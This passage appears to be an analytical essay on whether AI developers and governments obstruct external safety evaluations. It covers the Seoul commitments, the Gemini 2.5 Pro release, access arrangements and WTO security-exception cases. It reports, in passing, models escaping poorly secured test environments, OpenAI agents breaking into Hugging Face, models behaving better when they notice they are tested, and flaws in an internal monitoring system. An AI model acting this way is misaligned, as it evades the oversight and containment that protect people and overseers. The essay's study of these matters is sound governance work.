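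The companies' silence is the best evidence against them, but it is weak. One could argue that they let Sunak's account stand and that Britain relied on it when it built an institute to test the next generation of models. Germany's neighbours made a similar argument in 1969. The Court held that reliance mattered only if the state's own conduct had clearly and consistently signalled acceptance, and staying quiet after someone else's speech hardly does that. A company may also have been reluctant to contradict a prime minister publicly while still negotiating with his officials. Still, a company that knew the British government believed it had a promise, and did not correct that belief, deserves some criticism for lack of candour.

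If there was no promise, the missing access was non-cooperation at most. The institute could still examine Google DeepMind's models early and everyone else's after release, and nobody had stopped other developers from sharing. Meta did treat the British and American institutes differently, but the Bletchley statement gave a developer's own government a special role. The complaint also covered only about six months, while the institute was still being set up.

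If the companies had privately promised early access, the case would look much worse. Three of the leading developers would then have withheld what the institute needed to test models before release. Their combined effect could fairly be called apparent obstruction, though it would be harder to say this of each company alone. No published evidence settles whether they made such a promise.

The gap in access did not last, and the British institute later ran several pre-deployment tests. Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that, as of September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sharing models with both governments' testers, although no rule required it. The refusal that looked like a broken promise in April 2024 may have been partly a delay while the parties worked out terms.

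### The Seoul commitments and Gemini 2.5 Pro

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government. The commitments are voluntary, but they are firmer than the companies' recognition at Bletchley that testing was important, because most of them say what signatories "will" do.

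The more firmly worded commitments have many qualifications. Signatories will assess a model's risks before deploying it, and should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their home governments. They will be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Paragraph VIII requires them to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risk. A company can therefore keep the commitments without giving outside testers access, as long as it discloses this.

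The text also defines a home government as the government of the country where an organisation is headquartered. Google, which signed, is headquartered in the United States, although Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. So even the mention of home governments gives the British institute only a debatable claim.

The pledges came into question when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes its safety tests. TIME reports that Google published a short card 22 days later and, on 28 April, added 17 pages about specific evaluations. The new material mentioned outside testers but didn't name them. In early April, a Google executive had said that the release was "experimental", that the company had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a card with the production version. But by then Google had already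 offered the model to all its free users.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its word. Their open letter, organised and published by the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025), bases the accusation on paragraph VIII and calls the release "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It told TIME that the testers had included UK AISI and the private firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that UK AISI had received the model only after its release.

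A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, claims that Google broke the commitments "both in spirit and by the letter". This claim combines complaints of quite different strength. The weakest is about the institute's late access, because no signatory had promised anyone pre-release access. The complaint about the late report is somewhat stronger, because the Seoul text calls for companies to report a model's capabilities and limitations publicly, though it sets no deadline. A pledge that Google and other companies made to the White House in July 2023 fits this complaint more closely. They promised to publish reports for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, as Fortune (2025) pointed out.

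The complaint about the unnamed testers is the strongest. Google had promised to explain how outsiders took part in assessing its models, and it had earlier failed to answer a journalist who asked whether governments had tested this one. Google could argue that "third-party external testers" counted as an explanation, since paragraph VIII doesn't require names. But readers couldn't tell from this phrase whether any government had seen the model, which is the kind of information paragraph VIII is meant to make public. Google didn't disclose that until about five months after the release.

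Google was therefore probably at fault, but the damage was limited. Its conduct was non-cooperation, because it didn't stop UK AISI from testing the model after release or interfere with anyone else's tests, and it eventually named its testers. The case against Google would be stronger if it did the same with each new model, particularly if it kept using the word "experimental" to postpone its reports. Reporting in 2024 had identified Google DeepMind as the only developer that gave UK AISI early access, so giving late access in 2025 was a step back from its own practice, though it didn't break a promise.

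Other signatories did no better. When TIME wrote about the letter at the end of August, xAI had still published no safety report on Grok 4, which was released in July. OpenAI published the report on its Deep Research tool 22 days late. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model", according to Nolan. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, so that argument is relevant, but accepting it would let a developer decide for itself when its promise applies. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had picked Google because it was nearby. That was a reasonable choice for a British campaign, but anyone comparing companies should ask the same questions about all of them.

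### Whether criticism makes voluntary schemes compulsory

A company may object to being classified at all. It broke no law and joined a scheme that every document called voluntary, yet critics call it an obstructor for using the freedom the scheme offered. If the label drives away customers or invites pressure from governments, the scheme has become compulsory without any parliament voting for it. The pressure also falls mostly on companies that signed something, since the others have no pledge to break. A cautious lawyer would conclude that it is safer to sign nothing, or to sign only texts full of phrases like "as appropriate", and the wording agreed at Seoul suggests that some lawyers had already concluded this.

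This is a serious objection, but it confuses the freedom to join with the freedom to ignore what one has joined. The preamble to the Vienna Convention recognises free consent and good faith together. A state may stay out of a treaty, but it can't join and then disregard it. Company pledges lack that legal force, but the distinction applies equally to criticism. According to the UK government's record, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said at Bletchley that voluntary commitments would "not be meaningful without more accountability". Public criticism is often the only way to hold a company accountable for such a pledge, and it leaves the company legally free to refuse.

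The objection succeeds against careless accusations. Condemning a company because it once "recognised the importance" of testing would treat a polite statement as a duty that nobody accepted. Fault therefore has to rest on a text or on interference with others, and need alone can't establish it. A signatory should also be able to leave a commitment by announcing in advance that it will no longer follow it, much as Article 18 allows a state that has signed a treaty to declare that it won't join. The Seoul text partly allows this, because it lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly. After fair notice, a company that withholds only its own model is in the same position as one that never signed.

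Some unfairness remains, because a company that signs and falls short will attract criticism that a company outside the scheme avoids. The Center for AI Safety and PauseAI UK both want governments to replace pledges with binding rules. Such rules could treat signatories and outsiders alike, but they would openly impose the compulsion that the objection is about.

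## Judging the reasons developers give

A developer that seems to be obstructing an evaluation may have a good reason. If it had promised an institute its next model and then learned that hackers were inside the institute's network, it would be right to withhold the model. Even developers that promised nothing often give a reason, which deserves attention because the other parties may learn from it what they could change to get the access they want.

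### Five parts of a good reason

The test below is a synthesis, like the questions about conduct, and has no official standing.

1. Is the reason specific? It should name what could go wrong, with which model and through which evaluator.
2. Does it fit the access refused? The fear that someone will steal a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, is a reason to keep the weights in the building. It is not a reason to refuse questions sent from outside.
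3. Would a less restrictive arrangement meet it?
4. Does the developer apply it consistently, including to its contractors and customers?
5. Does the refusal end, or does someone review it by a fixed date?

Fit and less restrictive means come from proportionality, a test that courts in many countries use when a government restricts a right. In *R v Oakes* (1986), Canada's Supreme Court required a restriction to be rationally connected to its aim and to impair the right as little as possible. The EU's Court of Justice also asks whether a state pursues the aim of a restriction consistently. American lawsuits also require specificity, since a company that wants to keep documents secret generally has to show a specific harm. Time limits and reviews are common in emergency laws.

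A reason that is vague or doesn't fit the refusal is inadequate. If the only problem is that a less restrictive arrangement exists, the developer should offer or accept it. Inconsistency is more grounds for suspicion than a refutation. If an end date is missing, the developer can easily add one.

Courts also weigh the harm of a restriction against its benefit. The five questions omit this step because the classification of conduct already covers serious damage. But someone may still have to weigh the two, because a narrow and honest reason might not justify leaving a very dangerous model untested.

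### Forms of access

"Access" covers arrangements that expose a developer to very different risks.

| Form of access | What an evaluator can do with it | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the public version | Test whether the safeguards hold | Almost nothing new |
| A version with fewer safeguards | Measure what the model is capable of | A model that could help an attacker who got hold of the account |
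| The model's written reasoning | Look for signs that the model is hiding its abilities | Text that rivals could use to train their own models |
| Code, training data, logs and staff | Check how the company trains and monitors the model | Research methods and plans |
| A copy of the weights | Retrain the model or study its internals independently | The whole product |

By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models intended to be public or ready for production, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For GPT-5, it also gave some evaluators versions with fewer safeguards and let several read the model's reasoning.

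There is no agreed standard for how much access is enough. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Draft EU rules for the European Commission's own evaluations are much more specific, listing the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a developer gives its employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI.

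### Stolen secrets and careless evaluators

Theft is the most serious reason a developer can give. A developer can't get copied weights back, and an evaluator who has learned how a company trains its models will still know it if they go to work for a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI worried about this with embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside the company, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The measures under discussion in October 2026 included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

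Even strong supporters of outside scrutiny accept some of the reasons developers give. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for deep access to non-public information, but they want that access to be secure and recognise that some details are legitimately confidential.

A blanket refusal on these grounds usually fails because a less restrictive arrangement exists. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring system. The two researchers had access to code, documentation and some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and they used company devices that never left the premises, but they still found several new vulnerabilities. This makes it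 hard for OpenAI to claim that no outsider can safely see its code, though it doesn't show that the same arrangement would work for a group of twenty.

Restricted interfaces can also protect the evaluator. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train its next model to do well on them. UK AISI therefore wanted guarantees that companies wouldn't log its tests, according to *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports a similar protection in a 2026 pilot, in which Google DeepMind researchers say "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Arms inspectors have long worked under comparable rules, known as managed access.

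These arrangements don't help much when the evaluator needs the secret itself as evidence. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, the training method that makes a model unusually capable might also reward it for deceiving people. The evaluator can read everything and publish only a conclusion, but the public then has to trust the evaluator.

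A developer may also say that it trusts the evaluator's intentions but not its security. That was a good argument in 2026. Models had bypassed poorly secured testing environments and compromised outside systems, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The researchers wanted strict containment of cyber-capable models by the organisations that test them as well as those that build them. An institute that can't contain such a model shouldn't run it on its own machines.

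But the institute may not need to run the model itself. If the developer hosts the model and the evaluator only sends it tasks, the developer is responsible for most of the containment. Security objections are also harder to justify for developers that have had incidents of their own. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so OpenAI would have to show that an evaluator's security was worse than its own. A developer with a real concern can publish its security requirements in advance and tell the institute which ones the institute hasn't met. The institute then knows what it has to fix for the refusal to end.

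Evaluators can have the same concern about developers. SecureBio reserves the right to modify or decline an evaluation if protections against harmful use of its testing are inadequate.

### Legal liability and competition law

An evaluator's report can become evidence against the company that allowed it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company lawyer could reasonably fear that the next report would be used in court too.

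Concern about liability doesn't justify refusing testing altogether. If a model harms someone, the company's liability depends mainly on the harm and on what the company did to prevent it. Refusing a test removes some of the evidence but doesn't make the model less dangerous. Confidentiality terms can address part of the concern. Under contract excerpts published by OpenAI, a recipient may disclose information when a law or court requires it, but must try to limit the disclosure and let the other party take part in the proceeding.

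Some developers will soon be unable to go without a report. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research.

Narrower legal reasons are stronger because the developer can name the law and the remedy is fairly clear. Export controls may bar a developer from giving a model to certain foreign nationals, but it can choose evaluators whom the law allows or apply for a licence. Logs of customers' conversations may contain personal data, which the developer can remove before sharing them.

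Competition law is a good reason to refuse some exchanges between developers. American and European laws restrict agreements between competitors, and sharing sensitive information such as prices or release dates can be illegal in itself. If five developers agreed to delay releasing their models until all had passed a common test, someone might accuse them of restricting supply.

This reason doesn't apply when a developer refuses to give a model to an independent evaluator or a government, as long as the evaluator doesn't pass one company's plans to another. The evaluator can collect the information confidentially and publish only safety results. Rivals can also discuss testing practices to some extent. For example, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body set up by leading developers, published a joint report on how its members arrange third-party assessments.

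Barring embedded evaluators from working at two developers at once would reduce both the competition law risk and the risk of leaks. But there are few qualified evaluators, and such a rule would make it harder for them to compare companies. A developer that is unsure what the law allows can ask a competition authority. If it keeps citing the law for a year without asking, the legal risk is probably not its main reason for refusing.

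### Delay and duplicated tests

Suppose each of the Network's ten members wanted to test a new model for the 20 business days that AEF-1 describes as often necessary. If they tested one after another, the developer would wait 40 weeks. Few companies could accept that, and it would also delay any useful safeguard or security improvement in the new model. If they all tested at once, the wait would be four weeks, but the developer would still have to support ten teams.

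OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes that national institutes agree on methods and "recognize trusted evidence". This is mutual recognition, where one institute accepts another's result instead of repeating the test. It answers the objection well if the tests really are the same.

Evaluations that a developer calls duplicative may look for different things. In 2025 the American institute, CAISI, and the British one, UK AISI, both examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let an attacker impersonate users or reach system resources. UK AISI worked on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. If OpenAI had relied on only one institute, it would have missed many of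 these problems. A developer that complains of duplication should therefore be able to list the tests that overlap.

Mutual recognition also exposes a developer's information to more people. An institute can rely on another institute's result only if it knows which version of the model the other tested, with which tools, and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities. Bertuzzi (2025) reports that an EU network of evaluators had begun reviewing one another's assessments, and that the European Commission thought such reviews might intensify companies' worries about confidentiality. A developer can't reasonably object both to repeated tests and to all sharing of results.

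Testing can also start earlier. OpenAI ran some safety evaluations on near-final versions of its o1 model, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said in CNBC's *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and 'illicit advice'* that the later changes were too small to require new tests. If near-final versions are good enough for a company's own tests, they should be good enough for most outside ones. A short check of the final version could deal with the remaining doubt.

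### Findings too dangerous to share

Some results should not be circulated, such as a method that reliably makes a model give instructions for a biological weapon. The risk of spreading such a method is a very strong reason to limit what evaluators publish, but a weak reason for a developer to refuse the test, because the developer needs to know about the method more than anyone.

The usual accommodation is to give different readers different versions. After the summer exercise at OpenAI, the company received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. But CNA reports that METR and Redwood Research couldn't independently disclose where OpenAI had removed material from the summary. This was more secrecy than the danger required, since marking a removal wouldn't help an attacker but would show readers that the summary was incomplete. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency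 in future evaluations.

### Tests too unreliable to be worth it

A developer might argue that current tests are too poor to justify the staff time and the risk of leaks. Many evaluators would agree about the quality of the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was "very difficult" to ensure that results mean much outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations were becoming less accurate as AI systems grew more complex. Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) criticises short-term testing more generally because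 it reveals little about how systems perform in the real world.

Evaluators sometimes reach a similar conclusion about their own work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

These problems mostly affect reassuring results. If testers find a way to bypass a safeguard, that finding stands even if their other tests were poor. If they find nothing, the model may be safe, or it may have recognised the test, or the testers may have run out of time. Unreliable tests are therefore a good reason not to advertise a model as safe after a brief evaluation, but a much weaker reason not to let anyone look for flaws. Some reassuring results are exceptions. Mallen, for example, thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't pursue very long-term goals beyond the task at hand.

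Better access would also make the tests more reliable. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims that developers can keep control of their models. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt described as often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A developer can't give evaluators a few days and then refuse the next test because of the poor quality of their work. It also can't easily call such tests worthless if it publishes results from similar ones when it releases a model.

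Evaluators' independence is also a concern, but the evidence suggests that they are more likely to be too gentle with developers than too harsh. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, according to Reuters. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors. It says that payment never depends on the results, and some assessors decline the money. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but assessors may still want to be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A developer that doubted an evaluator's neutrality could let someone else choose the evaluator, which would also answer the developer's critics.

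### Taking part in form only

A developer can avoid giving a reason for refusal by agreeing to evaluation and then making it ineffective. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving evaluators only days to test its most powerful models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* summarises the report and quotes one tester calling the change "reckless". OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests on near-final models.

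The newspaper report relied partly on unnamed testers, and the length of access varied. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one company said its longest period of continuous pre-release access for an outside evaluator was more than three weeks, and another said more than two weeks. Those were the longest periods, however, and the shorter ones matter more here. SecureBio's published disclosure that it had four business days with Astra in 2026 is stronger evidence than the newspaper report and supports the same conclusion.

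Automation is a reasonable explanation for part of the change, because a computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight. Automation is less convincing as an explanation for the rest of the work, because experts who invent new attacks need time to think and often learn from one attempt what to try next. A busy release schedule is a weak excuse because the developer sets the release date, though it would be more convincing if the release fixed an urgent security problem.

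A developer can use its terms of service to deter outsiders from testing models that are already public. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter complaining that companies applied rules against misuse so broadly that researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action if they tested models without permission, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. They called for a "safe harbor", a promise that companies won't punish responsible research, and for direct channels for reporting flaws.

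The companies have a good reason for these rules, since a criminal and a researcher can send a chatbot identical requests for a bomb recipe. But that doesn't justify treating the two alike once the company knows who is asking. A safe harbour is less restrictive, though somebody has to decide who counts as a responsible researcher. The developer could use that decision to leave out its critics, but if nobody decides, anyone whose account the company blocks can claim to have been doing research. An independent body that vouched for researchers would avoid both problems, though it would need money and some way to detect abuse.

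A thorough evaluation can be useless to the public if the developer controls publication. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require evaluators to submit research publications for written approval, and treat everything evaluators produce with an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists several reports that evaluators published after such a review. But the quoted terms don't limit its right of approval to those grounds. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. That formally satisfies the fifth part of the test, but two years is a long time to withhold findings about a model that may have successors within months.

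### OpenAI's principles for outside assessors

OpenAI published more detailed terms on 22 September 2026. They set out four areas for assessment and seven principles for how the work should run, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*. OpenAI asks assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it manages the risks of an activity adequately. Assessors may also check whether the team followed the conditions in a safety case and whether training rewards deception.

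Under the principles, developers and assessors agree on scope and access before testing starts. Assessors disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and they control their own findings. Developers get time to fix problems before publication and may request redactions.

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix, because publishing it at once would help attackers while users had no protection. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) applies this practice to flaws OpenAI finds in other companies' software. OpenAI usually waits for the maker's consent before going public, but reserves the right to share the information without consent in certain circumstances. It should accept at least the same exception when outsiders find flaws in its own systems.

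A developer can reasonably ask an evaluator to delay publishing a finding if an attacker could use it and the developer is working on a repair. The two sides should agree in advance on the length of the delay, based on how long repairs take. OpenAI fixed the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, whereas retraining a model could take much longer. Many security researchers allow 90 days, which seems a sensible upper limit for most cases. During the delay, the evaluator should be free to warn the government or anyone in immediate danger, and to test the repair before the developer calls the problem solved. METR and Redwood hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes when they published their summary in October 2026.

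Releasing a model during the repair period is harder to justify. If the developer launches it while the evaluator is still keeping quiet about a serious flaw, the public takes a risk it doesn't know about. The evaluator should then at least be able to say that a serious problem remains, without describing how to exploit it.

The need for time to fix a problem isn't a good reason to delay findings about the company's own conduct. Suppose an assessor discovers that staff ignored a condition in a safety case. Publishing this doesn't help an attacker, and the company can't undo what happened. The company needs a few days to correct factual errors in the findings, but a longer wait would mainly give it time to prepare its reply.

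On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are better than those of the summer exercise in one important respect. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. To protect OpenAI from rumours, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which prevents OpenAI from suppressing a finding silently.

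The limits on access are harder to defend. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". But according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection".

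Those three grounds are too general to pass the first part of the test until OpenAI applies them to a particular document or system. The approved list is also poorly suited to protecting secrets. Apollo's staff could sign confidentiality agreements that cover every conversation, whereas a list lets the company choose which employees they interview. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, called the September promise an "overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. He may have a grievance, but he had also been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

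OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and expects to deepen them. It has told Transluce that it intends to allow broader access in a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. If OpenAI keeps the November limits in that assessment without giving a specific reason, it will look as though it broke a promise rather than started cautiously.

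## Judging the reasons states give

Governments give many of the same reasons as developers, and the same five-part test applies. Their reasons are harder to check because a government can classify the evidence and because usually no court or regulator above the government can demand to see it. A government can also refuse on behalf of companies that would have been willing to take part.

### Six reasons and the evidence for them

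A government that cites "national security" should say which concern it has in mind, because the phrase can mean several things. It may fear that a foreign institute will leak a model's weights, that a test will expose a weakness in a system its own armed forces use, or that the results will show a rival how far the country's developers have got. A recent break-in at the institute would support such a claim, as would a military contract for the model. A government can often disclose either fact without giving details. The claim looks weak if the developer already sells the same model to customers in the institute's country. If the concern first appears during a tariff dispute and vanishes when the two sides settle, the government probably raised it to gain leverage.

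A government may also claim sovereignty over the companies on its territory and argue, as Meta's spokesperson did in 2024, that they answer only to its laws. Sovereignty helps settle who may decide, but it isn't a reason to decide either way. The argument is strong against a foreign order backed by penalties, particularly one that conflicts with the company's duties at home, but much weaker against an invitation the company wants to accept. The other country is sovereign too, and if the model is on sale there, that country's government may check it like any other product.

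The complaint that a body's mandate reaches too far is the easiest to check, because mandates are usually public. Anyone judging the complaint should look for the words that grant the excessive power, or for an occasion when the body used a power it didn't have. The complaint is less convincing if the government making it helped to draft those words or has never proposed narrower ones. A later section covers one example, the United States' objection to a UN panel on AI.

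Unequal burdens are a problem in AI testing. Most of the developers whose models the institutes want to see are American, so American companies would do most of the work of providing access, while other countries would mainly contribute staff. A state could support this reason by counting the tests, staff hours and delays on each side. The count should also include benefits, such as the taxes and jobs a country gets from being home to the leading developers. Even a proven imbalance is a better argument for money, fewer tests or some favour in return than for staying out altogether.

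A government that doubts others will comply can point to past violations or to the lack of any way to detect them. Its sincerity is fairly easy to check, because a government with this worry should want stronger verification. If it also opposes verification, it is helping to sustain the doubt it gives as its reason. This doubt is also a weaker reason to refuse shared testing than to refuse an agreement to slow development, because a government that lets outsiders test its developers' models learns about their flaws even if no other government does the same.

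Finally, a government may fear that inspectors are spies. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The fear is more credible if inspectors have ties to intelligence services or ask questions beyond the agreed subject. A foreign government could reasonably raise this concern about CAISI, since the center's agreements allow testing in classified settings. The concern is less persuasive if the government also refuses tests held on its own premises with its own staff watching.

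### The WTO's answer to "only we can judge"

A government that cites security often adds that nobody else may judge whether security is really at stake. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has had to rule on that claim. Its main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), contains a security exception in Article XXI. This lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, even if the action would otherwise breach the treaty. The action must concern nuclear materials, concern arms and military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A member may also withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests.

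A WTO panel first interpreted Article XXI in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had restricted Ukrainian freight crossing its territory towards Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. From January 2016 the freight could enter only from Belarus, with special seals and registration cards, and from July Russia banned many goods outright. Russia did not try to show that these measures complied with the trade rules. It argued that once a member had invoked Article XXI, the panel could only record that fact. Ukraine replied that this would let the accused member decide the outcome of its own case.

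The panel first held that it could decide whether it had jurisdiction, as international tribunals generally can. To answer Russia, it then had to decide how much of Article XXI the words "which it considers" govern. They might cover only whether an action is necessary, or also what a state's essential security interests are, or even whether a war or emergency exists. The panel rejected the last reading, so a state can't qualify for the exception just by announcing an emergency.

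The 1947 drafting record supported this conclusion, and much of the support came from the United States. The American delegate warned that an exception for anything related to a member's security interests "would permit anything under the sun". He wanted some latitude for real security needs, but not for "measures which really have a commercial purpose". When the Australian delegate asked whether the ordinary dispute procedures would apply to the exception, the American delegate said they would.

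The panel next had to decide whether there had been an emergency, which it defined as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Russia was unwilling to describe the emergency it relied on and instead posed a "hypothetical question" about a country whose neighbour had unrest near the border, lost control of that border, and imposed sanctions, while refugees crossed over. The panel asked how closely this matched reality. Russia's representative said the hypothetical avoided disclosing secret information, and pointed to a Ukrainian government report that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the military conflict in the east.

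That was enough, because the panel could check the rest from public sources. By December 2016 the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict, and a number of countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. All of Russia's restrictions came after the emergency began. The panel expressly left aside the question of who was responsible for the emergency.

Russia also had to have essential security interests at stake. The panel took these to be interests in a state's basic functions, such as protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping public order. It let each member define its own security interests, but required good faith. A member can't relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest, and it has to explain the interest well enough to show that it is genuine. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more specific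 the explanation must be. Russia had said very little, but the panel accepted this because the emergency was close to war.

| Part of the security exception | Who decides | How strict the review is |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a war or emergency exists | The panel | Full review of the facts |
| What the state's essential security interests are | The state | It must act in good faith and explain itself |
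| Whether the action has a plausible link to those interests | The panel | Light: the action must not be too remote from the emergency |
| Whether the action is necessary | The state | None |

The WTO panel found no violation by Russia, an outcome the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* calls unusual. The panel upheld Russia's restrictions without asking for military secrets or second-guessing whether the restrictions were necessary. That is some comfort to governments that fear outside review, but it should worry everyone else a little, because a state near a real conflict can probably justify a great deal under this test.

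### The American view that nobody may review such claims

The United States, a third party in the case, largely agreed with Russia. In a November 2017 letter, it wrote that the panel "lacks the authority to review" a member's use of Article XXI. It later refined this position, accepting that the panel had jurisdiction in the sense that the WTO had properly set it up and referred the dispute to it. But it said the matter was "non-justiciable", meaning unsuitable for a court to decide. The United States argued that no legal criteria existed for judging what a state considers essential to its own security, and that national security was a political matter that WTO procedures could not resolve.

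The argument has some merit, because judges don't have access to a government's intelligence and don't bear the consequences if they wrongly dismiss a threat. Part of the 1947 record also supports the United States. Its delegate had said that nobody could accuse a member of violating the charter by an action that fell under the exception, although a country harmed by the action could still seek redress. But the argument doesn't prove as much as the United States needed, because a court that can't judge how dangerous a threat is may still be able to judge whether there is a war.

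A state that denies a court's right to review its security claims can sometimes prevent that review. The United States still denies that right. In December 2022, other WTO panels applied similar reasoning to American tariffs on steel and aluminium and ruled that no emergency in international relations justified them. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeal because the United States had been blocking appointments for years.

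### The duty to say why

A government can have good grounds for a refusal and still break a rule by failing to state them. The International Court of Justice reached that result in *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), a case that Djibouti brought against France.

In November 2004 a judge in Djibouti who was investigating the death of a French magistrate, Bernard Borrel, asked France for its file on the case. A 1986 treaty required the two countries to give each other "the widest measure" of help in criminal matters. Article 2(c) let either country refuse if it considered that helping was likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. Article 17 required reasons for any refusal. In June 2005 the French ambassador wrote that France was "not in a position to comply", but gave no reasons.

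The Court accepted that Article 2(c) gave France very wide discretion, but held that France had to use it in good faith. It therefore checked that France's reasons were among those the treaty allowed. It also checked that the decision came from the investigating judge, who had the power to make it under French law.

The judge had recorded her reasons in an internal document in February 2005. The file contained declassified intelligence papers, and she thought that handing it over would endanger French interests and agents. The Court found that these reasons fell within Article 2(c), but noted that her document didn't make clear why France couldn't send the file with the sensitive pages removed. France explained only during the case that the intelligence material ran through the whole file. The Court did not pursue the point, so its review of less restrictive alternatives was looser than the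 five-part test would require.

France lost on Article 17. It argued that Djibouti already knew which clause France was relying on and had in any case learned the reasons during the lawsuit, but the Court rejected both arguments. The Court added that citing Article 2(c) alone would not have been enough, and that France should have given Djibouti a brief explanation. An explanation helps the refusing state show its good faith and may let the other state change its request to avoid the problem.

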